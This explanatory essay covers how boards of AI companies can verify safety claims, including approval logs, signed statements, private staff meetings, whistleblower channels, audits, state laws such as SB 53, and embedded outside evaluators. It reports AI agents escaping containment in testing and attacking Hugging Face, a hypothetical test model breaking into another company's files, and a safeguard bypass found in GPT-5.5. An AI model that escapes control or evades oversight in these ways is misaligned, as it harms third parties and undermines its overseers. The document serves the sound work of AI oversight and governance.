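An executive has no right to keep his job, and directors can usually dismiss him because they have lost confidence in him, without the proof a criminal conviction requires. How sure they need to be depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If removing a good chief executive would do as much harm as keeping a bad one, they should act once they are more than 50% sure that he should go. That threshold rises to 80% if wrongful removal would be four times as harmful, and falls to 20% if keeping a bad chief executive would be four times as harmful.

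The 20% figure may seem natural for an AI company to people who think AI could cause a catastrophe, but it assumes that a replacement would handle the danger better and that the removal will last. A failed attempt also does harm. Because OpenAI's failed, three of the four directors who voted for it lost their seats, and Altman stayed in charge with a board he had more reason to trust.

Suppose that removing a bad executive is worth 100 to the company, that removing a good one costs 100, and that a failed attempt costs 40 either way. The directors would then need the following levels of confidence:

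| Chance that the removal lasts | How sure the directors should be that he should go |
|---|---|
| 100% | More than 50% |
| 75% | More than 57% |
| 50% | More than 70% |
| 30% | More than 97% |
| 25% | Even certainty isn't enough |

The numbers are invented, but they show why the directors could have been right about Altman and still wrong to fire him when they did. If the removal is likely to fail, stronger evidence that only the directors can see won't help much. They need evidence they can show to the people who could reverse it. A dated email in which the chief executive confirms something false may be worth more than a dozen damaging stories from a source the directors have promised to protect.

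The decision to dismiss Altman should have depended on the chance that the company would be better off without him, not the chance that he lied. A director could be 95% sure that an executive had misled her but only 60% sure that dismissing him would improve matters.

Waiting for better evidence also gives a dishonest executive more time to misinform the board. Even a week might have been too long if a dangerous release had been imminent, but the directors never claimed one was. Their best reason for haste was the fear of losing their majority. That fear could justify voting on 17 November, but it doesn't explain why they hadn't called Kwon on the 16th.

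The weaker measures require much less evidence than dismissal. A director needs no suspicion to ask for written confirmation, and one specific allegation is enough to justify interviewing a witness. A single documented false statement about a safety review could justify limits on an executive's authority, even if the statement was careless. Dismissal should normally require either a serious lie to the board or a pattern that several independent witnesses confirm, and the directors should hear the executive's answer first.

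## How can a board check safety processes without relying on the chief executive's word?

A board can have safety records and staff reports sent to it directly, so that the chief executive is no longer its main source of information. Most ways of doing this require little technical knowledge. They are much better at catching a false claim that a review took place than at catching a review that wasn't good enough.

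### One release, five checks

Suppose an AI company plans to release a model on 1 June. The model can write programs, search the internet and, as a late addition, send emails for its users. On 20 May the chief executive tells the board that the company's safety panel has approved the release. In fact the panel never looked at the email feature. It reviewed the model's hacking ability, but the testers had switched off the internet access that customers will have. The chief executive also doesn't mention that a test version of the model broke into another company's files in April.

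The simplest check is a log of the panel's decisions. Whoever runs the panel's meetings records each approval the same day, with the features it covers and any objections. The directors receive each entry at the same time as the chief executive. On 20 May, a director can look for the email feature in the log and see that it isn't listed.

The log should also identify the exact model. Engineers can do this with a hash, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if the files change even slightly. If the hash of the model going on sale doesn't match the one in the log, the panel approved something else. Engineers would have to include the model's settings and tools in the calculation, because an addition like the email feature could otherwise leave the hash unchanged.

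The log wouldn't reveal the April incident, because break-ins don't go to a panel for approval. It could even make the hacking review look better than it was, since the log would show the same approval whether the testers were thorough or careless.

The board could also require the head of safety to sign a statement before each release. She would confirm that the panel had approved this version and every feature in it, and that she knew of no serious incident or unresolved objection except those she listed. She couldn't honestly sign while the email feature was unreviewed. The part about incidents is more valuable. An executive who leaves the April incident out of a briefing can say later that he didn't think it was important, but a head of safety who knew about it and didn't list it would have signed and dated a false statement.

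American law has used signatures this way in finance since 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' accounts. That hasn't made them easy to convict. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the act. Several of his former finance chiefs testified that he knew about a huge accounting fraud, but he blamed them, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. A signature gives a board less protection if the signer can plausibly say that subordinates misled her, and none against an incident she never heard about.

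Directors are more likely to hear about such an incident from the people who do the work. The directors can meet safety staff regularly without managers present, much as the audit committees of companies on the New York Stock Exchange must meet separately with their auditors. Suppose 40 people work on safety and five of them know about the April incident. If the directors meet six of the 40, picked at random, there is a 58% chance that at least one of the six knows. If each person who knows has only a 50% chance of speaking up, the chance that the directors hear about it falls to 33%. One round of meetings could therefore easily miss the incident, but the odds improve if the meetings happen every quarter. Random selection also means that an invitation doesn't mark anyone as a troublemaker.

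A director could also ask each tester what they had wanted to test but couldn't. A tester might say that the model had no internet access during the hacking tests. The director might need help to judge how much that mattered, but she would at least know to ask about it.

A whistleblower channel lets directors hear from employees they wouldn't think to invite to speak with them. The person who receives the reports shouldn't work for the chief executive, and the directors should see every report, including those closed without action. They could also file a test report and time how long it takes to reach them. If no real reports arrive, the staff may have nothing to report or may be afraid to use the channel.

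Employees can't correct a chief executive's false statement to the board if they don't know about it. The directors could send members of the safety panel the part of the minutes that records what the chief executive said. If OpenAI's directors had done this after their December 2022 meeting, someone on the Deployment Safety Board could have told them which GPT-4 features that panel had approved.

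An outside auditor can list the features that the company released and look for an approval of each one, which would reveal that the email feature had none. To find the April incident, she has to start from the automatic logs of what the models did during testing and check that every alarming event was reported to the directors. If she started from the company's own list of incidents, she would learn only whether those incidents were real. She will also approve the flawed hacking review if she checks only that the testers followed a written procedure that doesn't mention internet access.

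| Check | False claim of approval | Omitted incident | Inadequate review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval log | Exposed as soon as a director looks | Not exposed | Not exposed, unless the entry describes the tests |
| Signed confirmation | Exposed before release if the signer is honest | Exposed if the signer knows about it and is honest | Rarely exposed |
| Private meetings | Exposed if directors ask about the approval | Exposed if someone who knows attends and speaks | Often the earliest warning |
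| Whistleblower channel | Exposed only if staff learn what he told the board | Exposed if someone reports it | Exposed if a tester reports it |
| Outside audit | Exposed, perhaps after release | Exposed if the auditor sees the automatic records | Exposed only by an auditor with technical skill |

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has adopted some of these checks since 2023. When it published the summary of the WilmerHale review in March 2024, it announced new governance guidelines, additional board committees and an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors.

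That August the Office of Senator Warren (2024) asked Altman in a letter how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board and whether OpenAI had penalized anyone who used it. The office also requested a list of every product that had bypassed a safety review. Any director could ask the same questions, and she needs the answers to know whether the hotline works. OpenAI opened the hotline about two months before it gave up contract terms under which departing employees could lose all their vested equity for criticizing the company. Those terms didn't apply to internal reports, but they gave employees some reason to be wary of the hotline.

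The bigger changes came with OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed it after securing 20 concessions, which Not For Private Gain (2026) examined a year later. When the company's directors decide a safety or security matter, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not its stockholders' profits. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees how the company develops and deploys its models. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can stop a single model's release without removing anyone, whereas the directors in 2023 responded to their concerns about Altman by firing him.

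Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that it had formally requested a delay twice. He said its requests for more information had delayed models many other times, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. This is his account of his own committee, and the public doesn't know which models he meant or what worried the committee. But a committee that has delayed releases is probably more than a formality.

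The SSC can use its power to stop a release only if it learns of a reason to. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff of its own to help oversee the company. It is also unclear whether anyone told the SSC about OpenAI's earlier failures to contain its agents before they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The campaign criticizes OpenAI, but the company could easily prove it wrong by saying who works for the committee and what the committee knew. If the committee's part-time members have no staff, company employees decide what they see, which leaves the members in much the same position as Toner and McCauley were.

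### An expert on the board

Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC on 9 September 2026. He can assess a safety test for himself, which the independent directors of 2023 could not. While working at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of the models' answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group.

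According to TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026), Christiano is also a nonvoting observer on the company's board. That seems to meet one of the attorneys general's conditions, which gave OpenAI a year from the restructuring to add a second director who, like Kolter, serves on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA* reported that Christiano also advises the US government on AI but will take no part in its dealings with OpenAI or its evaluations of models.

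In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He said his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

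By that standard, a company can't reassure people by appointing someone they trust, even Christiano. But outsiders can apply the standard only to what they can see. They can check whether OpenAI published a safety report, but not whether the report left out an incident. Directors can ask for the internal records, so they ought to hold an executive to a stricter standard than the public can.

A director with technical expertise reduces the board's need to judge AI risk by the chief executive's candor. In the example, Christiano could read the report on the hacking tests, notice that the model had no internet access and tell the other directors why that mattered. They would still have to decide how far to trust Christiano, but he isn't the person who wants to release the model.

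Christiano still couldn't notice a flaw in a test that nobody showed him, or tell from the model alone whether a panel had approved it. Even Sutskever, who worked at OpenAI every day, didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. Christiano may know better than a lay director which records to ask for, and he would be less likely to accept a vague answer. But he serves part-time, and the staff will usually know about a problem before he does.

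Expertise doesn't make the risk measurable for a board, either. Christiano said his percentages expressed his subjective beliefs and that he had no model that produced precise or stable estimates.

### When dishonesty about safety is illegal

Some states have begun to make honesty about AI safety a legal duty. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Roughly, a catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing such risks, follow it, and not mislead anyone about whether they do. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is a small sum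 for a company that spends billions on computing power.

The company in the example could be violating SB 53 if its framework required the panel to approve every feature and it published a statement that it had followed the framework. But SB 53 applies to statements by the developer, and a court might not count what a chief executive tells his own directors in private. The law also exempts a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable under the circumstances, so an executive who honestly but carelessly believed the panel had approved a feature might have to argue about whether his belief was reasonable.

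SB 53's rules on whistleblowers may help directors more. A large developer must give employees who work on the most serious risks a way to report them anonymously, and must share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It doesn't have to share a report with an officer accused in it. Under such a rule, directors wouldn't need an employee to approach them after a meeting, as happened with the test in India. But a skipped review of a chatbot might not be serious enough to qualify.

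A company can reduce its exposure under a law like SB 53 by promising less. Not For Private Gain points out that in May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules, separate from its older Preparedness Framework. In the older document, OpenAI commits to working with outside parties on evaluations and safeguard tests, but in the new one it says only that it "may solicit and obtain input". The new framework also applies mainly to released models, even though the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test. The older framework remains in effect, but OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 only for breaking the newer, weaker one.

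From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. SB 53 allows 15 days for most incidents. New York's attorney general will be able to sue developers that fail to report or make false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The short deadline would also help directors, because a company that has to tell the state within three days has little excuse for not telling its board.

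Illinois' SB 315 requires audits, which California and New York do not. A ban on false statements works only if somebody discovers a false one, and an auditor might do so even if no employee dares to complain. Congress is also considering a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

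### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to outside scrutiny before a law required it. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Altman promised the same for OpenAI and said the evaluators would have "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

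Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. In October it gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, office space, company hardware and about as much access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors have. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can insist on narrowly defined redactions, but METR can say publicly that it disagrees with them. But when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post.

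OpenAI announced agreements with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the research teams and choose which employees they talk to. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The AI safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

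The lack of access to Slack is a serious gap, because the best document in the case against Altman is Kwon's Slack message to Murati about GPT-4 Turbo. Evaluators at OpenAI today would probably not see such a message unless someone showed it to them. METR's team at Anthropic might not see one either, because legally privileged material is off limits there and the company could argue that a message from its general counsel is privileged.

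The four groups will mostly study OpenAI's models and tests. Transluce will look at the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, so it could notice if testers had left something out. Apollo will examine whether models have tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use, and might find an unreported incident. But thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They would probably all miss a false claim that a panel had approved a feature. That gap matters less to a board that receives the panel's approvals directly than to the public, which has no approval log to check. Such a board mainly needs outside help to judge whether the tests were good enough.

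Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Being able to report refusals would be useful for directors too, because a list of the questions management wouldn't answer shows them where to look next.

Employees also have to feel safe talking. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but even if the firings were justified, they could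 discourage other employees from talking to evaluators.

AI companies also choose who evaluates them. Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, which it will pay directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. The risk is familiar from financial auditing. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. Congress later made audit committees, rather than managers, responsible for hiring and paying public companies' auditors. An AI company's board could likewise hire and pay safety evaluators and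 have them report to it directly.

Even a fully independent evaluator may be unable to show that a model is safe. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal way around them within six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't verify the final version, which left the public with "OpenAI's word", according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the settings tested.

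### Who keeps the records?

All of these checks depend on records, and the chief executive's own staff write and store most of them. The operators at Three Mile Island threw away failed tests, so an inspector reading the remaining paperwork would have thought the plant nearly always passed. Directors can make it harder to hide failures by having computers record test results automatically and send a copy somewhere the company's managers can't alter it. If the automatic records showed 40 test runs and the company's files showed 31, an auditor would know to ask about the other nine.

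In a lawsuit filed on 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents in testing, though it told investigators there had been more than 80, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws rather than SB 53, although an unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another law.

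No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, and that Bonta was singling it out over something every major AI lab had found. The two totals might also differ for an innocent reason, such as one public report covering several small incidents. But if the figures are right, someone who counted only the public disclosures would have missed about two-thirds of the incidents. Whether the SSC had the higher number isn't publicly known, but it would be a good test of the committee's oversight.

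A safety panel can also keep perfect records without examining much. Directors who can't judge the reviews themselves can still check how long the panel spends on each one and how often it sends a model back. If the panel has approved 60 releases in a row, each within a day of getting the results, its members probably aren't reading those results closely.

More records won't help a board if nobody has time to read them. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, Mother Jones reports. A part-time board would do better to pick one release at random each year and have an auditor who reports to the board trace it from the first test to the final approval.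 Because the staff wouldn't know in advance which release would be picked, they would have a reason to keep honest records of every release.
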